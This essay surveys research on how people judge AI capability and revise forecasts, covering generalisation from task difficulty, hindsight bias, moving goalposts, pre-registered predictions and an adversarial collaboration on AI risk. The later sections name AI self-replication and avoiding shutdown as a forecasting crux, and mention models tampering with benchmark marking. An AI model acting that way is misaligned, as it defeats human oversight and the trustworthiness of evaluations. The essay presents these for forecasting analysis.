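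When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random in a pilot, most people didn't change their estimate. Most pairs of questions are barely related. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom is weak evidence of ability in arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in maths as closely linked to ability in physics, but much less so to ability in literature.

To get more useful examples, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and then used more of those pairs. The 18,972 examples therefore contain far more changes of belief than a random sample would, so they can't show how often people generalise in everyday life.

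BERT's predictions suggest that people react more to wrong answers than to right ones. Across random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance that a person would revise their belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect belief about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to. Projection predicts this reaction to a mistake on an easy question, although Vafa and colleagues warn that such patterns don't always hold.

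### Why a stronger model could do worse

Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can perform worse in use, because people choose which tasks to give it. In their hypothetical example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. People use the first model only for arithmetic, so it gets everything right. When people see the second model do multivariable calculus, they trust it with all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong.

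In one real case from their data, people who saw the model Llama-2 answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic sum, which it then got wrong.

They also scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 did best (0.569 out of 1) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, did worst (0.466). They then counted a wrong answer 99 times as much as a right one, to represent a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it is right. With that weighting, GPT-4 did worst (0.379) and Alpaca did best (0.392).

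That difference is small, and the expectations were BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The score also doesn't reward GPT-4 for making fewer mistakes. With a weight of 99, it depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model on the questions it got wrong. People would have doubted GPT-4 slightly less on those questions, but it got fewer wrong, so its users might still have come to less harm.

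Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among several projects. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, so over a certain range, making the AI system larger lowers total output. A worker who underrates the AI still gains as the system grows, but more slowly. The model shows how such a loss could happen, but it is not evidence that the loss occurs in practice.

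### An experiment in which easy mistakes made little difference

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether an AI's mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones. They recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. In the study, 577 adults in the United States watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from very simple to fairly complex. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

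Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who expected the tool to succeed more often had reason to bid more.

| What participants had seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One mistake | 27 cents |
| Three mistakes | 24 cents |
| Five mistakes | 21 cents |
| Mistakes on simple diagrams | 23 cents |
| Mistakes on complex diagrams | 25 cents |

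More mistakes lowered bids, but the difficulty of the mistakes had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had expected difficulty to matter, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's findings. The result rules out a large effect on average bids, but not a modest one. It is consistent both with no effect and with a difference of about 3 cents, which is how much two extra mistakes lowered bids.

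The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because human projection may not predict any difference in this experiment. Everyone saw the same ten tasks, so participants who saw the tool fail at simple diagrams also saw it succeed at complex ones. In the example with strong and weak students, failing an easy task divides the odds that a student is strong by 5, and succeeding at a hard one multiplies them by 5, so the two together return the probability to 50%. Failing a hard task and succeeding at an easy one also cancel out.

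This is exactly true for any set of tasks in the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

If two observers see a system attempt the same tasks, their beliefs about its ability should depend only on how many it solved, not which ones. Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment avoided this problem by showing each participant a single result.

Anthis and colleagues had a different reason for their hypothesis, which was that failures at simple tasks would make the tool seem unpredictable and people would therefore pay less for it. Their result is evidence against that, at least when the pattern of failures is easy to see. They suggest that participants in both groups could tell where the tool failed, so neither pattern left them very uncertain. People similarly rely on calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation.

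Averaging the bids could also hide an effect of a clear pattern. The new diagrams ranged from simple to complex, so somebody who had learned that the tool fails at simple ones could bid less for those and more for the others. Their average bid would be about the same as that of somebody who had learned the reverse.

Some evidence suggests that easy mistakes still matter. Participants who had seen them reported slightly lower expectations of AI in general on a questionnaire about topics such as productivity (p = 0.036). Among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five easy mistakes reduced bids significantly more than five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this effect while exploring the data, so a new experiment would need to confirm it. People who follow AI may have grown used to its odd failures by 2026.

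### Whether people judge machines like people

In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people forgive a machine less readily than a person, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. As Anthis and colleagues summarise it, people stopped using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and punished them more harshly than human advisers. In other experiments, people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux think human projection, which influences what mistakes people hold against a system, may help explain these conflicting findings, because it can make people either too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on which results they see.

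Comparing how people behave after an AI mistake with how they behave at other times can exaggerate the mistake's effect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases where an AI recommendation contradicted something people were almost sure of and they barely changed their minds. On the next task, they revised their beliefs 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. After adjustment for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point and was no longer significant, although one of the two other measures still showed a small effect. Much of the original gap probably came from people who rarely change their minds, whatever the AI has just done, rather than from a loss of trust.

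People also judge an AI differently from another person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After every 12 questions, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Workers who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. When they thought they had done badly, they lowered their estimate for the other person much more than their estimate for the AI.

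This fits the gentler slope that Dreyfuss and Raux found for ChatGPT. People seem to believe that tasks they find hard are also harder for an AI, but that the difference in difficulty is smaller for an AI than for other people.

Across subjects, however, people expected the AI to be more uniform than a person. Kelly and colleagues chose AI systems and people with similar scores in each topic, and showed most workers the real scores after every round. The workers still expected skill in one topic to extend to the others much more for an AI than for a person. Even after 16 rounds, they rated the better AI systems about 0.6 points above equally good people. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a similar effect in controlled simulations, where beliefs about an AI's ability at one task affected beliefs about its ability at others, and suggests that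 users form one general picture of an AI rather than a separate expectation for each task. Chatbots encourage this because they offer many abilities under one name.

### Ordinary users and experts

The participants in these experiments were mostly online workers or parents judging a tool they might use, not experts judging how fast a field is progressing. Kelly and colleagues say their results may not apply to experts who work with AI regularly, and leave that question to later research.

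Dreyfuss and Raux cite two studies of professionals who were experts in their own work but not necessarily in AI. In the first, from 2023, highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. In the second, good AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight.

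The machine learning experts in METR's trial with programmers knew about AI but were still wrong about how much time it would save. They were forecasting an average effect, though, so their error doesn't show whether they had generalised from how hard tasks are for humans.

The participants in these experiments guessed how one system would do on another task, while an expert judging progress may also have to guess what future systems will do. Experts know more about how models learn, which should help them expect a jagged frontier. But they may be projecting too when they choose a milestone for AI, such as an olympiad medal, because it is hard for people. The three-step method could test this by having AI researchers forecast a model's result on one task, see whether it succeeds or fails on another, and then forecast again.

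## Explaining results after they are known

Participants in the three-step experiments gave an estimate before they saw each result. People who follow AI in the news usually hear the result first, then decide what they would have expected and why it happened. Psychologists have studied several ways in which this order keeps evidence from changing people's views.

### Remembering that one expected it

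Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003). The essay *Hindsight bias* describes one in which students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. The experimenter told each of four groups that a different outcome had happened: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. A fifth group was told nothing. The students then said how likely they would have considered each of the four outcomes.

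When people were told that an outcome had happened, they thought it had been more likely, even if it hadn't really happened. Being told the outcome also changed which details of the story they considered relevant, and they were mostly unaware of both effects. In further experiments, people overestimated what they would have known without being told, and what others had known.

The study is famous, but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists two replications that failed and one that succeeded. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants.

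A person who gave AI a 10% chance of an olympiad gold medal in 2025 may later remember giving it 40%, which makes the medal seem to carry 1.3 bits of surprise instead of 3.3. They may also misremember what they thought a medal would be evidence for. If they had thought a medal four times as likely under fast progress as under slow, the result should move them considerably toward believing in fast progress, but they will learn nothing from it if they now feel that a medal was coming either way.

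The medal is an example of how knowing a result changes which details seem relevant. In hindsight, Google DeepMind's silver the year before looks like an obvious sign of gold. If the two companies had failed, the more relevant detail would have seemed to be that leading public models didn't earn even bronze on the 2025 problems.

People can't unlearn an outcome to check how predictable it was. A commenter on the forum post *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* suggests instead training a language model only on texts from before the event and asking it for a forecast. Another commenter doubts that anyone could keep all traces of the outcome out of the training texts.

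### Checking only the unwelcome results

People also judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, which psychologists call biased assimilation. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed the death penalty. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The experimenters varied which research method went with which finding, so neither side could prefer one study merely because its method was better.

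Both sides rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted. After reading the same mixed evidence, the two groups also reported that their views had moved further apart.

Later work supports the first finding better than the second. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and polarisation in how people said their attitudes to capital punishment had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concludes that people who start with a moderate view sometimes become more extreme after seeing mixed evidence, but not often.

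Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them to be weaker.

A surprising result often deserves close examination, because it is more likely to come from a faulty test. But checking only the unwelcome results introduces a bias, even if every correction is right. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 questions, and the marking is wrong for one in ten of both the passes and the failures. An enthusiast who checks only the failures finds four that should have been passes and reports 64. A sceptic who checks only the passes finds six that should have been failures and reports 54. Someone who checks everything reports 58.

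### Almost right, or right but early

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed up political experts whose predictions had clearly failed. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, summarises the defences he found as being off on timing, having had a close call and having had bad luck. People on both sides of the AI debate use these defences.

Forecasters whose predictions have not come true can say that they were wrong only about the timing. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In May 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. On the sceptical side, Gary Marcus published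 *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was much better than its predecessor. In November 2024, when journalists reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains, Marcus presented this as confirmation of what he had been saying for years.

Either man may turn out to be right about the direction, but a missed date should still lower a forecaster's confidence. Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely. Under the first, a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving within five years, and under the second, it has a 10% chance. If the five years pass without it, belief in the first theory should fall from 50% to 18%. Someone who says "right but early" and is as confident as before has ignored that evidence. A warning with no date, like the one in the title of Marcus's article, can't miss a deadline, so its author can keep calling it early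 indefinitely.

People whose forecasts narrowly fail can say they were almost right, whether they predicted success or failure. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point below the gold threshold, so an enthusiast who had predicted gold that year could say this. So could a sceptic who had predicted no gold a year later, when the company's new system scored exactly enough for gold.

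Both would have a point, since 28 is much better evidence of mathematical ability than 5. But people rarely use the argument against themselves. Tetlock made this the subtitle of a 1998 paper: "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". An enthusiast who takes partial credit for the near miss of 2024 should give the sceptic partial credit for the narrow pass of 2025.

**Bad luck.** Many users found GPT-5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in August 2025. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had seemed "way dumber" because the software that picks a version of the model for each question had broken down. People discount AI successes too. In March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo began to beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, a younger champion, Ke Jie, wrote that even if AlphaGo could beat Lee, it couldn't beat him.

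Both explanations gave a cause specific to the occasion, and both could be checked. If Altman was right, the same users should have got better answers once the software was working. Ke Jie played an improved AlphaGo in May 2017 and lost all three games.

Forecasts sometimes fail through bad luck, but a forecaster can use this excuse only if they gave a probability beforehand, and they can't use it often. If two independent forecasts of 90% are sound, the chance that both fail is one in a hundred.

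### The AI effect

People can also protect a view by changing what counts as success. The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a mark of intelligence once a machine does it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked around 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Douglas Hofstadter popularized the joke as Tesler's Theorem in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Pamela McCorduck recalled in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, that whenever a computer did something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking.

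These anecdotes come from people who worked in AI or wrote about it and were tired of the critics. Santoro and Monin (2023) later ran experiments on a slightly different tendency and gave it the same name. In the main experiment, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where the research was done, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. People see AI as fairly close to humans in some of these attributes, such as using logic or language, and far behind in others, such as having a personality or being moral.

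Participants who had read about AI rated the second kind as more essential than those who had read about trees did. The research included five studies with 5,111 participants in total. In the last study, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

This shows that news about AI can change what people emphasise about being human. It doesn't show that they abandon a standard of intelligence when a machine meets it, because nobody in the main experiment had set a standard beforehand. Nor does everyone respond to AI by distinguishing humans more sharply from machines. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that machines with social and emotional abilities can make real people, such as employees, seem less human, but that machines with abilities no human could have had the opposite effect. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, asks whether people will get used to AI and stop reacting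 this way, and nobody knows yet.

### When a new standard is fair

Changing a standard after a machine meets it is sometimes justified, because the machine's success can reveal that the test was poor. People who do this are often accused of moving the goalposts. Chess is the best-known case. In 1979 Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This showed that winning at chess did not require general intelligence, and people who had thought like Hofstadter would have been wrong to keep the old test just to be consistent.

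*Summits and Goalposts* (2026), an essay on this question, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When astronomers who believed in an Earth-centred universe met awkward observations, they added extra circles to the planets' paths, which explained what they had already seen and little else. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was off its expected course, they proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it had to be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, and degenerating if they only absorb the bad news. (A progressive change can still be wrong. Astronomers explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist.)

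Three questions help to separate a fair change of standard from an excuse:

1. Did anybody point out the old test's weakness before a machine passed it?
2. Does the new standard predict anything?
3. Does the person apply the same standard to failures as to successes?

The essay's example is the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The best systems then scored about 5%. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024, and Chollet and his colleagues released a second version in 2025 and a third in March 2026. The essay argues that this wasn't moving the goalposts, because each version tested abilities that the designers had named, such as exploring and planning.

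The series does well on the first question because Chollet's 2019 paper listed weaknesses of the first version five years before o3's score. The series also has a stated end, since Chollet wrote in December 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

The essay is too generous on the second question. Each new version of the test implies that people will find it easy and current models will find it hard, and GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the third version when the essay appeared. But designers can choose puzzles that current models fail, so a low score at the start does little to support the theory behind the test. How long models keep failing is more informative, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

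The third question is whether the people who cite the scores interpret them consistently. A sceptic who said that 80% on the first version meant little, then cited 0.43% on the third version as proof that AI can't reason, needs to explain why the third version is a better test. Otherwise they are violating conservation of expected evidence. An enthusiast who dismissed the 0.43% as meaningless and then celebrated the 62.7% has the same problem.

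Enthusiasts change standards too. When METR's first trial found that AI slowed programmers down, some enthusiasts pointed to the effort it saved. This explanation fails the first question because nobody had made effort the standard beforehand, but it passes the second because it predicts that developers will keep using AI even if it isn't faster.

### Does it matter which came first?

Lakatos gave credit for new predictions, but philosophers disagree about whether it should matter at all if the theory or the evidence came first. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a theory accommodates a fact if somebody designed it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without having been designed to. A theory can therefore predict something that everyone already knows. Einstein, for example, is often said to have predicted the oddity in Mercury's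 orbit, because he apparently didn't use it to construct general relativity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the argument back to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory couldn't correctly predict something surprising by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper was struck by how easily followers of Marx and Freud could explain any event. He concluded that a scientific theory must rule something out, and so risk being refuted. He thought scientists could keep a theory for the time being if it survived its tests, but he didn't think survival made it probable.

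A theory can get support from facts it was built to fit. Some philosophers have gone so far as to deny this, but Colin Howson showed that they are wrong. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, replacing each one, and gets 600 black. They conclude that about 60% of the tickets are black. They built this hypothesis entirely from the data, and the data support it very well.

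Howson and the economist John Maynard Keynes held that support for a theory depends only on how well it fits the evidence and on whatever other reasons there are to believe it. Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought it seemed real because people who propose a theory before the evidence comes in usually have some other reason to believe it. If they were only guessing, he thought, the fact that they guessed first would add no support.

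A thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes this hard to accept completely. One person watches 99 coin flips with no obvious pattern, then recites them and predicts heads for the next. Another person writes down predictions for 100 flips in advance, gets the first 99 right, and has also predicted heads for the last. The two have the same theory and the same evidence, but nearly everyone would trust the second person's prediction more.

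Maher's explanation is that the second person probably has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 600 billion billion billion. Even if only one person in a billion billion could foresee coin flips, a method would still be hundreds of billions of times more likely than luck. Marc Lange then changed the example so that the 99 flips alternate between tails and heads. Now both people seem about equally likely to be right about the next flip, because anyone can see the pattern. So in Maher's version, predicting the flips in advance matters because it is evidence of something observers can't see directly.

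Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify a hidden fault that is especially common in arguments about trends. Real data contain random errors, and a theory overfits if it follows the errors as well as the trend. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any past data and still forecast badly. A formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike estimates how well a type of curve will forecast:

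score = log-probability of the data under the best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose a straight line with two parameters gives a set of past benchmark results a log-probability of −20, and a wavy curve with eight parameters gives them −16. The curve fits better, but subtracting one point per parameter gives the line a score of −22 and the curve −24, so the line is the better choice for predicting the next result.

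Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If both propose the same theory, or if observers can score both theories, it makes no difference who predicted what. Otherwise, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and there is no similar evidence for Annie. On this view, accommodation is a fault only when the person's method doesn't guard against overfitting.

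This seems the best answer for AI, and it is mostly consistent with Keynes's view. A forecaster who publishes the equation of a trend line and the data behind it can be judged largely on those. But most views about AI progress are loose collections of claims and exceptions. A sceptic can attribute a good result to leaked answers, for example, and an enthusiast can attribute a poor one to bad prompts. Each exception works like another adjustable parameter, and outsiders can't count how many there are.

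### What a recorded prediction adds

Writing a prediction down lets the forecaster look up the probability they gave instead of relying on a memory that hindsight may have altered. It also lets other people see that the forecaster didn't choose the exceptions to suit the result. It doesn't make the theory behind the prediction any more likely to be true.

That is also why people object when someone falsely claims to have predicted a result. *State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate, describes a scientist who passes off an accommodation as a prediction, and quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner's view that this is close to fabricating data. Her lie doesn't change the theory or the evidence, but it gives the false impression that the theory was tested.

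A successful prediction can still mislead if nobody counts the failures. If 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, one of them on average will get all ten right. That person's record will look as if it came from Maher's reliable method to anyone who doesn't know about the other 1,023. The same thing happens when a commentator makes many predictions and later quotes only the ones that came true.

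Dellsén points out that accommodation has one advantage over prediction. Nobody can have doctored old data to fit a theory that didn't exist yet, whereas someone who has publicly made a prediction may be tempted to make the data agree with it. A company that announces that its next model will pass a test, and then runs and marks the test itself, may face the same temptation. Its prediction is more convincing if somebody else marks the test, as the olympiad's coordinators did for Google DeepMind.

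## Fixing predictions and their meaning in advance

Before a result is known, a forecaster can record its probability and what they will conclude if it happens. Most people who publish predictions about AI record only the probability, so they can interpret the result however they like afterward.

### Why a probability is not enough

Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic each give a 20% chance that an AI system will score at least 70% on a new test of bookkeeping. It scores 74%, a result that carries 2.3 bits of surprise for both of them. The enthusiast then says that AI will soon be running accounts departments, while the sceptic says that the questions must have leaked. Unless they recorded beforehand what such a score would mean, we can't tell whether they already held these views or came up with them after seeing the result.

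The 20% forecast doesn't determine how strong the evidence from a high score would be, because it is an average over everything the forecaster considers possible. Say the enthusiast is 40% confident that AI agents will soon be good at real bookkeeping. They might give a high score a 35% chance if that is true and a 10% chance if it isn't, which averages 20% and makes the score fairly strong evidence. But they might instead give it a 20% chance either way, in which case the score is not evidence at all.

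A prediction is pre-registered if its author recorded it and the rule for judging it before anyone knew the result. To prevent the argument about bookkeeping, the two forecasters would also have needed to record what they would believe after each possible score.

### A complete registration

Here is how a forecaster might do this for an imagined benchmark, LedgerBench, which tests whether an AI agent can prepare a small company's monthly accounts.

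| Item | What the forecaster writes |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | In the benchmark makers' 2028 trial at 200 small companies, auditors will find no serious error in at least 90% of the accounts that the best AI agent prepares alone |
| Present belief in the hypothesis | 40% |
| System | The highest-scoring model on sale to the public on 1 June 2027 |
| Task version | LedgerBench 2.0, all 300 private problems |
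| Elicitation budget | The makers' standard harness, one attempt per problem, at most $20 and three hours each, no human help |
| Date and source | The score on the makers' website on 30 June 2027 (void if there is none) |
| Cheating | An attempt is a failure if the makers' reviewers find that the model used hidden answers or tampered with the marking |
| Contamination | Void if the makers find that any of the problems had leaked |

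The forecaster then gives a probability for each range of scores, supposing that the test isn't void, and the belief they will hold afterwards.

| Score | Probability | Belief in the hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 20% | 70% |
| 40% to 69% | 50% | 40% |
| Below 40% | 30% | 20% |

By conservation of expected evidence, the later beliefs must average out to the present one, and they do:

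0.20 × 70% + 0.50 × 40% + 0.30 × 20% = 14% + 20% + 6% = 40%

An enthusiast might first have written 70%, 45% and 35%. Those beliefs average 47%, which is above their present belief of 40%, so they would have to raise their present belief or lower the one they would hold after a low score. The check catches only inconsistency. Somebody who writes 40% in every row passes it, but has committed to ignoring the benchmark and can't cite it later if they like the score.

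The rows about cheating and elicitation would have determined whether some predictions about real models were right. A prediction that GPT-5.6 Sol would have a time horizon of over 24 hours would be wrong if cheating counts as failure and right if it counts as success. A prediction that GPT-6 Astra would score over 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would be right with one harness and wrong with the other.

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding its outcome. Vague criteria are common. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human next year", and can grade it only as mostly false, because AI is much better at some things than others. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems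 in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so this forecast can be scored without dispute. The forecaster had given that outcome a 40% chance, which makes the surprisal 1.3 bits.

Carefully written criteria can still be ambiguous. *AI and Its Consequences* gives a 90% chance that by March 2027 AI agents will do software tasks that take people eight hours or more, at a 50% success rate, according to METR "and/or other publicly available evaluations". METR's estimates for the best models of early 2026 were already above eight hours, but the success rates that OpenAI published for its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October 2026. The prediction probably came true, since OpenAI's tasks aren't all software engineering, but the result would have been clear if the prediction had named METR as the only source.

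The same list includes a better-defined prediction about an AI chess arbiter. It assigns a 40% chance to an AI system that can tell when a player has broken the touch-move rule, which requires players to move a piece they have touched. The system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in over 90% of ambiguous cases.

Sometimes nobody runs the test that would settle a prediction. *Hurtling through 2026* checks its author's capability predictions partway through the year, with two AI models as advisers. The advisers thought AI could probably already make a certain kind of video game from a one-paragraph prompt, because people were selling games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that most of those games had taken more human work than writing one paragraph, but thought a good harness could probably produce a game that met the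 criteria. Registering the prediction in advance would have meant specifying who would try to make the game and with what tools.

### Conditional forecasts and cruxes

The beliefs in the last column of the LedgerBench table are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities for one event on the supposition that another event happens. Conservation of expected evidence lets a forecaster work some of them out from others. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a forecaster, Alice, who gives a 20% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and if it is, she would put the catastrophe at 28%. If it isn't, she must put it at

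(20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65 = 15.7%

A question's value of information is how much its answer would change a person's belief, on average. It can be expressed in bits of surprise. Alice, who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, expects 0.722 bits of surprise when she learns whether one happened. If she first learned whether AI was copying itself in 2030, that would fall to 0.707 bits on average. The answer would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which made the question relatively informative by the standards of the study.

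A conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. A forecaster might think a catastrophe is more likely if the United States passes strict AI laws, because Congress would probably pass them only after something alarming had happened. The same forecaster may still believe the laws would reduce the risk.

A crux is a question whose answer would bring two people who disagree closer together. Good cruxes are rare because the two people must also disagree about how likely each answer is. If they agree on that, the gap between their forecasts on the original dispute, in percentage points, can't be expected to shrink, because each person's possible later forecasts must average out to their present one.

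Rosenberg and colleagues give an extreme example. One person puts extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree because the first gives the transformation a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%, so they will agree almost completely by 2030, when they know whether it happened.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

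Real disputants were much harder to bring to agreement. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and to settle beforehand what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), ran one in April and May 2023 on the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

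Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were worried about AI. Most were safety researchers or other well-informed researchers, and staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, had recommended some of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

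Forecasts changed little after two months of this. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in the worried group lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each side could list most of the other's best arguments.

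The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, this question would have removed more of their disagreement than any other question that resolves by 2030. The study gives details for the median pair, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

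| Do evaluators find these abilities? | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The study's average of the two is about 22%. Weighting "yes" and "no" by that average gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale the study uses to measure disagreement, the crux closes 5.35% of the disagreement.

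If evaluators find these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they did in 2023. The question reduces their expected disagreement only because the answer is more likely to be "no", and years without such a finding would make Yael less worried.

Some people on the same side also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean, which their probabilities for the event would not have revealed. One worried participant said a "yes" would raise their forecast by 10 points because dangerous AI would be coming sooner. Another said it would make them slightly less worried because it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem.

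Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the worried group's was about five well-known researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If at least three of those researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. This question would be expected to widen the disagreement.

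Many of the most debated results were nearly useless as cruxes. The median forecast on either side would not change if the United States economy grew by more than 4% a year, or if AI systems wrote popular apps and published academic articles on their own. The median sceptic's forecast would also not change if an AI solved new mathematical problems.

The cruxes closed so little of the gap partly because someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 1%. People may also have different events in mind when they answer the same question. If asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that barely meets the criteria. The organisers also didn't ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together, which might change more minds than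 any one of them alone.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by a median date of 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

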